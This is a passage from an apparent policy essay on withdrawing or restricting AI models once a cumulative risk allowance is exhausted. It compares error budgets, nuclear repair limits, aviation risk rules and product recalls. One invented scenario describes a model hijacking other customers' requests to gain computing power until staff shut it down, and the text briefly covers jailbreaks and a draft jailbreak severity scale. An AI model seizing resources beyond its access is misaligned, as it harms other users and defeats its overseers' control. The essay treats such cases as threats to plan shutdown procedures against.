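An abrupt shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries people could die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models once they are part of many other products. They recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Contracts should allow for withdrawal and exempt it from any guarantee of continuous service, so that the developer does not come under pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

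Developers also need a written plan that states what triggers action and who may take it. Some triggers should work automatically, because software can fail before people have time to meet. In 2012, a trading glitch cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Companies can also give many people the authority to act, as Toyota did when it let any worker on the production line stop the line by pulling a cord.

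In another invented case, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests between one and two in the morning to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all users except those on a small approved list. By five, the security team has worked out that something has hacked the service, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. The company then keeps its older models offline too until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

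Since 2023, others have filled in parts of this plan. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a direct line to cloud operators, who could physically shut down the hardware at the developer's request. Ansari finds that several major companies already have documented procedures for slowing, suspending and terminating access. OpenAI, for instance, emails customers before it retires a model and gives them time to switch. That works for a planned retirement, but there would be no time for such notice in an emergency.

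Work on triggers has progressed less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for giving too little detail about what would trigger its last resort, which is removing a model from the market or deleting it. After the June suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. A scale like this could provide a trigger for one kind of failure.

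An exhausted allowance would be a very clear trigger for withdrawal, but it doesn't fit well into a plan designed for incidents. In an incident, something goes wrong with a particular model, and the developer repairs it, tests it and restores the service. When an allowance runs out, there may be nothing to repair, and the regulator then has to choose which models to withdraw when all of them are behaving as they did the day before.

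### Choosing what to withdraw first

A reasonable approach is to start with the measure that removes the most hazard for each unit of benefit lost:

score = hazard removed ÷ benefit lost

The regulator adopts the measure with the highest score, recalculates the scores of the others, and repeats. The benefit lost is how much more valuable the model is than the next best option, so a better alternative reduces the loss and raises the score.

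In the earlier worked example, the monthly hazard left after a halt is 0.0007. Model A accounts for 0.0004 of it, and B, C and the open-weight model D account for 0.0001 each. Withdrawing A would remove 57 percent of the total. If the developer instead restricted A with filters and identity checks, and this cut A's hazard by three quarters, it would remove 43 percent of the total.

To compare the two, we need figures for the benefits. Suppose that A provides 50 units of benefit a month, B 25 and C 10, and that restricting A reduces its benefit by 10 units.

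| Measure | Hazard removed per month | Benefit lost | Hazard removed per 10 units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict A | 0.0003 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Withdraw C | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Withdraw A outright | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.00008 |
| Withdraw B | 0.0001 | 25 | 0.00004 |
| Withdraw A after restricting it | 0.0001 | 40 | 0.000025 |

The regulator would restrict A first and then withdraw C. Together these steps remove 0.0004 of hazard a month, as much as withdrawing A outright, but lose 20 units of benefit instead of 50. The overshoot in the first year falls from 42 percent of the allowance to 18 percent. Further reductions would sacrifice much more, because the last quarter of A's hazard can be removed only by giving up four fifths of its benefit. D isn't in the table because nobody can withdraw it.

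The estimate that restriction removes three quarters of A's hazard is shaky, because filters often work less well than their designers hope. A model that nobody can run, by contrast, certainly produces no answers. Even so, restricting A ranks first in this example as long as it removes at least a quarter of A's hazard.

The hazard removed also depends on what people do next. If A's former users move to B and D, and a quarter of A's hazard reappears there, withdrawing A removes only 0.0003. The same correction applies to restricting A, since some people would leave then too. The relevant risk is therefore A's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government in June.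 The company benefits from this finding, but if it is right, suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce that particular danger.

The scores rank the possible withdrawals but don't set a point at which to stop. A strict regulator would withdraw every model on the list, while a more lenient one could set a minimum score and leave in place any model whose withdrawal scores below it.

### Hard cases

Replacing a model with an earlier version counts as withdrawal if nobody can still use the newer version. But the earlier version has its own hazard. If A's predecessor has a hazard of 0.00015 a month, the swap removes 0.00025, or 36 percent of the hazard left after the halt, and the developer shouldn't get credit for A's full 0.0004. The older version may also have the same fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues include removing previous versions in what they call full market removal.

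A new filter that blocks one ability is a restriction, because the model continues to run for everything else. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter against a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The filter stops that technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so for those requests the user gets something like a rollback. A regulator couldn't enter 99 percent in the table above, because the figure covers one known technique, while the hazard rate covers every way the model might lead to a catastrophe. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

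A developer can also release one set of weights as two products with different filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. If Anthropic had withdrawn only Fable 5, the general public would have lost access while the same weights kept running with weaker filters. A halting rule should therefore apply to the weights, and assessors should estimate the hazard of each product that runs on them.

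Retiring a model but keeping its weights counts as withdrawal if the company's staff also stop using it. The hazard from use falls to zero, but somebody could steal the weights, or the company could bring the model back. Keeping the weights also lets researchers study the model, and lets users have it back if assessors later find that they overestimated its hazard. The storage would need strong security, and the halting rule would need a condition for redeployment, such as approval by an independent reviewer. Without such a condition, the withdrawal would be a suspension that the company could end whenever it liked.

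## Cumulative risk limits in software, nuclear power and aviation

Engineers in software, nuclear power and aviation count failures or risk against a limit and decide in advance what to do when they reach it. When a Google service reaches its limit, the team stops releasing changes but keeps the service running. A nuclear plant that reaches its limit may have to shut down its reactor. Aviation regulators give airlines a deadline to repair a defect, and the aircraft usually keep flying until then.

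### Error budgets in software

Google sets a reliability target for a service and treats the failures the target permits as an error budget. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies this to an online game with a 99.9 percent target. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail.

If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. The freeze lasts until the game is back within its target, and people can keep playing during it. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and address the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the count.

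Teams freeze releases because changes cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, likewise traces most outages at Google to deploying changes. A freeze removes the largest source of failures and leaves users with a version that mostly works.

Another, simpler reason to keep the game running is that the budget counts failed requests, and every request fails while the game is off. A tenth of a percent of four weeks is about 40 minutes, so an hour offline would exceed the budget.

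A freeze works only if the service meets its target when nobody is changing it. Google Cloud describes a hypothetical service with the same 99.9 percent target, in which background errors normally affect 0.05 percent of requests, using half the budget. During a freeze, the bad days gradually drop out of the 30-day window and the budget recovers. If background errors affected 0.12 percent of requests, the freeze could last forever without bringing the service back within its target. Likewise, under Gan's formula, halting development cannot meet a ceiling that the running model already exceeds.

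### Core-damage limits at nuclear plants

A US nuclear reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If one of two redundant pumps fails, the operator typically has a fixed time, such as seven days, to repair it or shut down the reactor. Under an optional programme based on the industry guideline NEI 06-09, the operator can instead calculate the deadline from the risk.

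The *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to approve such programmes, sets out the limits. Operators track the risk of damage to the reactor core and the risk of a large early release of radioactive material. The limits for a release are a tenth of those for core damage.

| Core-damage limit | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Extra probability of 1 in a million since the equipment failed | Take extra precautions, such as postponing other risky work |
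| Extra probability of 1 in 100,000 since the equipment failed | Treat the repair deadline as missed |
| Total rate of 1 in 1,000 per year | Not enter this condition voluntarily; treat the deadline as missed if it arises |
| 30 days, however low the risk | Treat the deadline as missed |

Suppose a pump failure raises the rate of core damage by 0.0002 a year. The extra probability reaches the allowance of 1 in 100,000 after 0.00001 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The operator must take extra precautions from the second day. If a second component fails after ten days and the extra rate rises to 0.0008 a year, the operator has used 55 percent of the allowance. The rest will last two more days, so the deadline moves from day 18 to day 12.

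EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2006), an industry draft, doesn't let a plant operator reset the time allowed for repairs by fixing one component while another is still past its original deadline. Without that rule, a plant with a series of overlapping faults could run indefinitely at elevated risk.

The consequences of missing the deadline depend on the equipment. In the NRC's example, the operator must stop the nuclear chain reaction within six hours and reach cold shutdown within 36. The plant keeps its licence and can restart after the repair. If workers fix the equipment during the shutdown, the operator can call off the shutdown.

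A freeze on changes would do little here, because the extra risk comes from running the reactor with less backup than its designers intended, not from modifying it.

Shutting down a reactor can also be dangerous, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops and still needs cooling. In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (1993), a study for the NRC, Mankamo, Kim and Samanta found that when the systems that remove this heat are faulty, shutting down is not necessarily safer than running the reactor during the repair. EPRI says that flexible deadlines can reduce risk partly by causing fewer unnecessary changes of operating mode. The NRC has also offered plants of one design a change to the conditions that force an urgent shutdown, provided that the operator assesses and manages the risk (Federal Register, 2006).

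The allowance of 1 in 100,000 applies to one episode and renews once the equipment works again. At least every two years, the operator also adds up the risk from all extended repairs and compares the yearly average with a guideline, also 1 in 100,000 per year. A plant that used one full allowance every year would reach it. If the average exceeds the guideline, the operator must take corrective action to keep future risk within it, but doesn't have to shut the plant down, and the risk already incurred has no further consequence.

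### Fleet-risk limits in aviation

Regulators expect large airliners to have no more than about one catastrophic accident per ten million flying hours from faults in the aircraft. When a dangerous defect is found and is likely to exist in other aircraft, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, must issue an airworthiness directive, which orders specific action by a deadline. EASA's guidance treats how long to allow as a question of cumulative risk.

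EASA gives the example of an aircraft that spends a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk. This nearly doubles its average lifetime risk (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9), which may be more than the public should accept. EASA suggests allowing defects to add about one third to the basic design risk, averaged over the aircraft's life.

To see how this leads to a deadline, suppose that the design risk and the extra third together must stay within one in ten million per hour. The extra third is then a quarter of the total. Over a life of 60,000 flying hours, that quarter is a probability of 0.0015. If ten serious defects turn up in that time, each can use 0.00015. A defect that adds a one-in-a-million risk per hour would use its share in 150 hours, or about two weeks for an aircraft that flies ten hours a day. A defect ten times as dangerous would use it in 15 hours, which in practice means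 grounding the fleet.

EASA also has to consider what the public loses when aircraft stop flying. It can weigh the cost of a repair programme against the risk, but no saving justifies a significant long-term breach of the safety requirement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds up the expected harm across a whole fleet. Its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* multiplies the expected number of times a fault will occur by the chance that it causes an accident and by the number of deaths in such an accident. The version cited here is a draft replacement for the 2011 handbook. The FAA released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

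In one of the handbook's examples, the entertainment system on an airliner has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flying hours. At that rate, an engineer should expect about 8.8 more over the fleet's remaining 33 years. The engineer estimates a 0.5 percent chance of a short circuit causing a crash, and a 68 percent chance of a given person on board dying in the crash. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.03 (for smaller aircraft like this one, the FAA weights accidents by the share of occupants killed instead of counting deaths). This exceeds the guideline of 0.02, so the defect needs a mandatory repair. But the risk over the two years that the average aircraft would wait for the repair is only 0.003, so the fleet can keep flying.

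The 0.5 percent figure depends heavily on judgement. The example's text assumes that one in 20 burnt-through control boxes starts an uncontrollable fire, but its worksheet gives one in four. Using the worksheet's figure would make every result five times as large.

For larger aircraft, the draft has a guideline of three expected deaths between the discovery of a defect and its repair, or one if the repair is meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger airline flight. The draft also limits the risk per flying hour. The FAA should consider urgent action if a passenger's hourly risk of death reaches one in a million, and aircraft should not carry commercial passengers for any period while that risk is above one in 100,000. The FAA does not have to act on any of these figures. A review board considers them alongside other factors, including its confidence in the estimate.

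### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it did not ground the 737 MAX.

In early December, the FAA used its fleet-risk method to estimate that, if nobody corrected the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing around 2,900 people. That toll is nearly a thousand times the three deaths at which the current draft handbook treats a condition as a safety issue. The FAA nevertheless let the MAX fly while Boeing prepared new software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when the US House transportation committee released it.

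The FAA's method makes the decision easier to understand. The agency uses the lifetime total to decide whether a defect needs correcting, and the much smaller risk before the correction to decide whether the fleet can fly in the meantime. The lifetime estimate covered about 4,800 aircraft over 30 to 45 years, but most had not yet been built, and only about 350 were in service that winter. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in the following three months or so was about 1 percent.

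On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had again pushed the nose down after a sensor gave false readings. The pilots used the cut-off switches described in the FAA's instructions but could not regain control. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and EASA followed on 12 March, when the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents. Its grounding lasted 20 months.

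The FAA's estimate of a 1 percent chance was probably too low, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the MAX fleet had accumulated only about 150 aircraft-years of service. At a rate of one crash per 150 aircraft-years, the chance of another by 10 March would have been close to 50 percent. The real risk may have been lower, because a single crash is weak evidence of the true rate and pilots had since received a warning. Even so, the fleet's record implied a crash rate more than 60 times higher than the FAA's estimate did.

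A tighter limit could have compensated for some of that error. At about 190 deaths per crash, the FAA's estimate implies one expected death every seven to eleven weeks for the aircraft then flying, ignoring any benefit from the new instructions. Counting from early December, an allowance of three deaths would have run out between May and July. The stricter allowance of one death, which the FAA now proposes for preventing a second accident, would have run out in late January or February, before the Ethiopian crash. But that would have prevented the crash only if the FAA had responded by grounding the fleet, which the draft doesn't require.

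The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) recommends showing the uncertainty around each risk estimate. If the whole range lies above the guideline, the FAA can conclude with reasonable confidence that the risk is too high. If the range includes the guideline, the FAA cannot tell from the analysis whether the risk is too high. The report describes the methodology as an initial attempt at systematic risk assessment and recommends ways to close its gaps.

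### Whether AI risk comes from change or from operation

| System | What counts against the limit | Response when it runs out | How the allowance renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google service | Failed requests in a recent period | Freeze releases, keep running | Old failures drop out of the period |
| US nuclear plant | Extra risk while equipment is out of service | Shut down or take another required action | The operator repairs the equipment |
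| US airliner fleet | Expected harm before a repair | Reconsider the deadline, possibly ground the fleet | Airlines repair the defect |

A freeze suits a system whose risk comes mainly from changes, called "step risk" in AI, while a shutdown suits one whose risk comes from operation, called "state risk".

AI has both, and nobody has a figure for it comparable to Google's 70 percent. Google can count its outages and look up their causes, but there have been no AI catastrophes to study in this way.

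A new AI model, like a new software release, can contain flaws that nobody has found yet. But Google has good reason to trust the older version of a service, because millions of people use it and frequent failures show up within hours. A few months of normal behaviour from an AI model give much less assurance, because a flaw that could cause a catastrophe might appear only in rare circumstances or under a determined attack. A freeze on new models would keep them from adding undiscovered flaws, but it would not show that the existing models were safe.

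The size of the possible harm also makes AI more like a reactor than an online game. Google can exceed its error budget, learn from the failures and recover. Nuclear regulators can't wait to learn from core damage, so they set the allowance at a tiny probability and require action when a plant reaches it, even if no damage has occurred. They also limit the rate of risk as well as the cumulative total. An AI regulator could likewise require withdrawal of any model whose hazard rate was too high, however much of the total allowance remained.

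But the nuclear and aviation limits apply to faults. The ordinary risk of running a reactor without faults doesn't count against its repair allowance, and a reactor with a fault can return to full service once the fault is fixed. A cumulative AI allowance would also count the risk from models that are working as intended and so have no fault to repair.

Aviation has one closer precedent, the limit of validity. This is the number of flights or flying hours up to which an aircraft's structure has been shown not to develop widespread metal fatigue. An aircraft that reaches the limit must stop flying, even if inspectors have found no cracks. But the limit concerns wear in that aircraft, and a model's weights do not wear out.

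The MAX case is a reason to be cautious about the estimates behind such a decision. The FAA knew which system had failed, had records from the fleet and could study a crash. AI assessors would often have none of these advantages. The FAA could also correct its decision after the second accident, but a regulator might not have that chance after an AI catastrophe.

One response is to count each model's risk at the high end of its estimated range. Suppose assessors' best estimate for a model is 0.0004 a month, but they cannot rule out 0.001. An allowance of 0.02 would last 50 months at the lower figure and 20 months at the higher one. Using the higher figure would protect against an error of that size, but if the best estimate were right, people would lose the model two and a half years too early.

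## Product recalls and stocks already sold

Regulators of cars, medicines, pesticides and refrigerants have had to decide what to do about dangerous products that customers already own. They sometimes order a repair, sometimes ban further use, and sometimes stop production but let people keep using what they have.

### How a vehicle recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road vehicles and equipment such as tyres and child seats in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* page for owners, a recall begins when the manufacturer or the agency determines that a product creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum safety standard. The manufacturer usually decides first. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) attributes 123 of that year's 997 recalls to the agency's influence, though those 123 covered just over half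 of the 31 million vehicles and other items recalled.

The manufacturer then files a report with NHTSA that describes the defect, the products affected and the planned remedy. Within 60 days it must write to every registered owner. If it has no repair to offer by then, it must still write, and it writes again when the repair is ready. The remedy is free and is normally a repair, but it can be a replacement, a refund or, rarely, the repurchase of the vehicle.

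Between 2021 and 2025, manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79 percent of vehicle recalls. Larger recalls tended to take longer, so the quick ones covered only 53 percent of recalled vehicles. In 41 recalls, covering about six million vehicles, the remedy took more than a year.

Most owners can keep driving while they wait for a repair. For some defects, the manufacturer or NHTSA advises people not to drive the car, or to park it away from buildings, but owners can ignore the advice. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress, states that the agency has no authority to force consumers to fix their vehicles. Federal law bans the sale of a new vehicle with an unrepaired recall defect, but not of a used one, so a defective car can be resold without being fixed.

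Manufacturers report recall progress every quarter. NHTSA considers a recall mature after five quarterly reports, and if too few owners have responded, it can order the manufacturer to notify them again.

### How many recalled products get fixed

| Recalled products | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Vehicles up to three years old | About 87% |
| Vehicles recalled in 2024 | 73% |
| Vehicles recalled from 2012 to 2022 | 66% |
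| Tyres, child seats and other equipment recalled in 2023 | Under 28% in each category |
| Consumer goods, 2014–2016, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Children's products recalled in 2022, including unsold stock | 46% |
| The same children's products, counting only those with consumers | 22% |

Car recalls do better than tyre and child seat recalls mainly because owners have to register their cars, which gives the manufacturer a name and address to write to. The address is often wrong. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. Door-to-door canvassers in one pilot study found that nearly half of the registration details were inaccurate, mostly because people had moved or sold the car.

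The figures for consumer goods come from recalls overseen by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The 65 percent rate in Williams's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) covers 865 cases and includes goods still in warehouses and shops, which are easy to retrieve. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the campaign group Kids In Danger, looked separately at goods that people had taken home and found a rate of 22 percent. That average rests on the 34 recalls with usable data, out of 96 that the group asked about, and companies had blocked the release of records for many of the largest. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that consumers return or discard only 6 to 10 percent of recalled products.

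Some of these rates are too pessimistic. The Government Accountability Office audit *Consumer Product Safety Commission* points out that someone who hears about a recall of a cheap toy may throw it away. That removes the danger, but the recall statistics count the toy as uncorrected.

The audit also shows that compulsory recalls can be slow. The CPSC must offer the company a hearing before ordering one, and the company can then challenge the order in court. The commission had brought only six such cases since 2010. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product can stay on sale in the meantime unless the commission separately asks a court to stop sales. The commission therefore negotiates whenever it can, which gives companies considerable influence over the terms.

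### Recalls by remote update

A car maker that can update a vehicle's software over the internet doesn't need the owner to visit a workshop. In 2024, recalls that relied at least partly on remote updates covered about 6.8 million vehicles, most of them Teslas.

One of Tesla's largest such recalls concerned Autosteer, a feature of its Autopilot system that steers the car while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Over the next two years it asked for data, widened the investigation and met with the company. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on 5 December 2023 to issue a voluntary recall. The defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing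 it. A week later Tesla began sending out software that made warnings more prominent, added checks and suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

The update was due to reach 2,031,220 cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90 percent had it by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025. A later software recall, for failing to detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3 percent by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026). A recall to replace air bags, which cannot be done over the internet, took longer. Tesla had only 487 cars to fix, but NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) shows that completion was 25 percent in the first quarterly report and still only 75 percent after six.

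A high completion rate means that the cars received the remedy, but the remedy may not work. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the Autosteer recall because of crashes in updated cars and the results of its own early tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the update and that drivers could easily reverse it. But other remote repairs have satisfied the agency. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power steering in about 376,000 Teslas after the company had fixed the fault remotely.

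Waymo's driverless taxis are closer still to a closed AI model, because the company owns the cars as well as controlling their software. In late 2025 it recalled its fleet because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. By the time Waymo filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on 10 December, every affected car had the new software. The report explains that Waymo could be sure which cars were affected because it owns them. But the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, was soon investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin in January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus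 safety violations* (2026).

Waymo has also restricted what its cars may do before it has a repair. When it found that they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on the service and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded that all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April 2026. According to a separate NHTSA letter, Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways, while engineers worked on the software. An AI developer could make a similar partial withdrawal by switching off a model's ability to operate other software, and wouldn't need to understand the underlying fault first.

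### A medicine withdrawn and readmitted

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a drug for multiple sclerosis that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004, after it cut relapses by about two thirds in trials.

In February 2005 Biogen Idec and Elan, the makers of the drug natalizumab, suspended sales and stopped giving it to trial participants. Two people in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills or severely disables, and one had died. Both had been taking natalizumab with another drug, interferon beta-1a. Nobody knew how common the infection was among other patients or whether the combination was to blame. Researchers then found a third case, in a man with Crohn's disease whose death doctors had attributed to a brain tumour.

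The companies and outside experts used the suspension to look for more cases. Yousry and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that they had evaluated more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found none. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 (plausible range 0.2 to 2.8) over an average of 18 months' treatment.

The FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market in June 2006. It judged that the benefit to some patients justified a risk of that size, and many patients had told its advisers that they would accept it. Under the new restrictions, doctors were to prescribe the drug on its own, generally to people whom other treatments had failed. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to join a registry, and doctors had to check each patient for signs of infection after three months, six months and every six months after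 that.

People continued to develop PML, as the FDA had expected. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) reported 212 confirmed cases by early 2012 among almost 100,000 patients, or 2.1 in 1,000. This was about double the 2006 estimate but within its range. By then researchers also knew who was most at risk. The rate was below 0.1 in 1,000 among patients with no antibodies to the virus that causes PML. It was about 11 in 1,000 among those who had the antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressive drugs and had been on natalizumab for more than two years.

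The natalizumab case supports temporarily withdrawing an AI model when its hazard is very uncertain and could be high. A suspension gives assessors time to investigate, and the model can return for registered users if the results are good enough. But the drug's assessors had a list of everyone exposed in the trials and could examine them for a recognisable disease. People assessing an AI model would have no comparable way to count early cases of a catastrophe that has never happened.

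The FDA could also weigh risk and benefit for the same person. A patient with severe multiple sclerosis may reasonably accept a one-in-1,000 chance of PML to avoid losing the ability to walk. A company that uses an AI model to write software gets the benefit, but almost all the catastrophic risk falls on other people, so the company's consent does much less to justify that risk.

### What happens to existing stocks

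US pesticide law separates the decision to cancel a product's registration from the decision about existing stocks. A company needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a pesticide. If the EPA cancels the registration, it may still let people sell and use existing stocks, with conditions, if this is consistent with the purposes of the law. Existing stocks are products that the company had already packaged, labelled and released for shipment before the cancellation.

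Manufacturers often request ordinary cancellations themselves, perhaps because the product no longer sells. If there is no serious safety concern, the EPA typically gives the manufacturer a year to sell its remaining stock. Shops can keep selling their stock, and farmers can keep spraying theirs, until it runs out, provided they follow the label.

The EPA was much stricter with DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli, onions and cabbages. The agency asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for safety data in 2013 but did not receive a study of DCPA's effects on the thyroid until 2022. The study indicated that exposure during pregnancy could change fetal thyroid hormone levels, which can permanently impair a child's brain development. The EPA estimated that pregnant workers handling DCPA could receive four to 20 times the dose it considered safe for a fetus. It also found that treated fields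 could remain dangerous for 25 days or more, although the label for many crops let workers back in after 12 hours.

On 6 August 2024, the EPA suspended every DCPA registration with immediate effect, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The EPA concluded that an ordinary suspension, which lets the company request a hearing first, would take too long. The order banned the use of existing stocks as well as their sale, so farmers could not legally spray DCPA they had already bought. AMVAC agreed to give up its registrations, and the EPA cancelled them that October.

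The difference in treatment follows from the hazard. Using up the last containers of a pesticide that is about as safe as its competitors does little harm and avoids waste. But if each day of use endangers fetuses, it makes no sense to ban only new production, because existing stocks would continue to endanger them. A rule for AI could likewise allow a low-hazard model to be phased out gradually but require a high-hazard one to be shut down immediately.

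A run-down period for a model would need a fixed end date, however. Farmers eventually use up their existing stock, but using a model doesn't deplete its weights, so permission to use existing models until they ran out would never expire.

### The gas left in old refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest environmental parallel to a halt in AI development. It phased out the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Production for most uses ended in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. The treaty did not require anyone to collect the gas already inside existing equipment. Scientists call this stored gas a bank, and it has been leaking out ever since.

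Lickley and colleagues estimated the size of these banks in a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications*. They combined production records, leakage rates for each type of equipment and atmospheric measurements, and allowed for errors in all of them. They found that the banks of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, were larger than recent international assessments had suggested. Leaks from these banks could account for much of the emissions at the time, apart from an increase in CFC-11 after 2012. If nobody captured the remaining gas, it could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as nine billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

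The six years are the projected effect of the gas still in the banks and exclude the effect of gas that had already leaked. Even so, the production ban has been a success. International assessors expect the ozone hole to recover around 2066, and it would not be recovering at all if companies had kept making CFCs. A halt that leaves existing stocks alone can therefore be well worth having and still leave substantial, avoidable harm.

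Old stocks also make it harder to detect cheating. In a 2021 paper, Lickley and colleagues estimated that sources other than the known banks emitted about 23,000 tonnes of CFC-11, 18,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 8,000 tonnes of CFC-113 a year between 2014 and 2016. To reach such figures, scientists must first estimate how much gas is leaking legally from old equipment, and any error in that estimate carries over to the result. Inspectors enforcing a halt in AI training would have a similar difficulty if data centres could lawfully keep running old models, because they would have to distinguish that work from secret training on the same kinds of chips.

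The CFC banks were a less severe problem in one respect, because they could never leak more gas than the equipment held when production stopped, while the hazard from a running model has no built-in limit. If equipment leaks 4 percent of its remaining gas each year, for example, half is gone after 17 years.

### Recalling a model that has no defect

A vehicle recall depends on finding something wrong with a particular product, but an AI risk allowance can run out without any model being faulty. A legislature could declare that any model still running after the allowance runs out counts as defective, but the duties of a recall would then be hard to apply. A carmaker must repair its defective cars, and the recall ends when it has done so, whereas the developer of a sound model would have nothing to repair and so could not end its recall that way.

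A recall authority would probably accept the restrictions on model A in the worked example as a repair, since they removed three quarters of its hazard and product safety law tolerates some risk. But the remaining quarter would add to the overshoot, so a legislature that wanted repaired models to stay in use would have to specify how much more risk it would allow.

The usual procedure is also slow. NHTSA and Tesla took 28 months to go from the start of an investigation to the first software update. At the example's combined hazard of 0.0007 a month, leaving four models running for 28 months would add 0.0196, almost a second allowance. A halting rule could avoid much of that delay by taking effect when the allowance runs out, so that no agency had to prove a defect in each model. Developers would then have a strong incentive to dispute the risk estimate instead, and the rule would need to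 specify whether a model keeps running during an appeal. The pesticide law's emergency power is the better precedent here, because the suspension stays in force while the company contests it.

Withdrawing a closed AI model is easier to complete than a car recall. A car maker has to find two million owners or wait for their cars to install an update. The developer of a closed model can cut off all access through its own servers within hours, whether or not customers cooperate. Models on customers' own machines are more like cars, and published weights are more like unregistered child seats, because the developer doesn't know who has them.

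A developer that can switch a model off so quickly has less need for a long run-down period, but hospitals and other customers may still need time to move to something else. A year's notice would use 6 percent of the risk allowance for model B and 24 percent for model A. If all three closed models had three months' notice, they and open-weight model D would together add 0.0021 to the total risk in that period, just over a tenth of the allowance. To stay within the limit, a regulator would have to stop development and give notice while that much was still left. After the three months, D alone would begin to take the total over the limit.

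## Suspending and revoking licences

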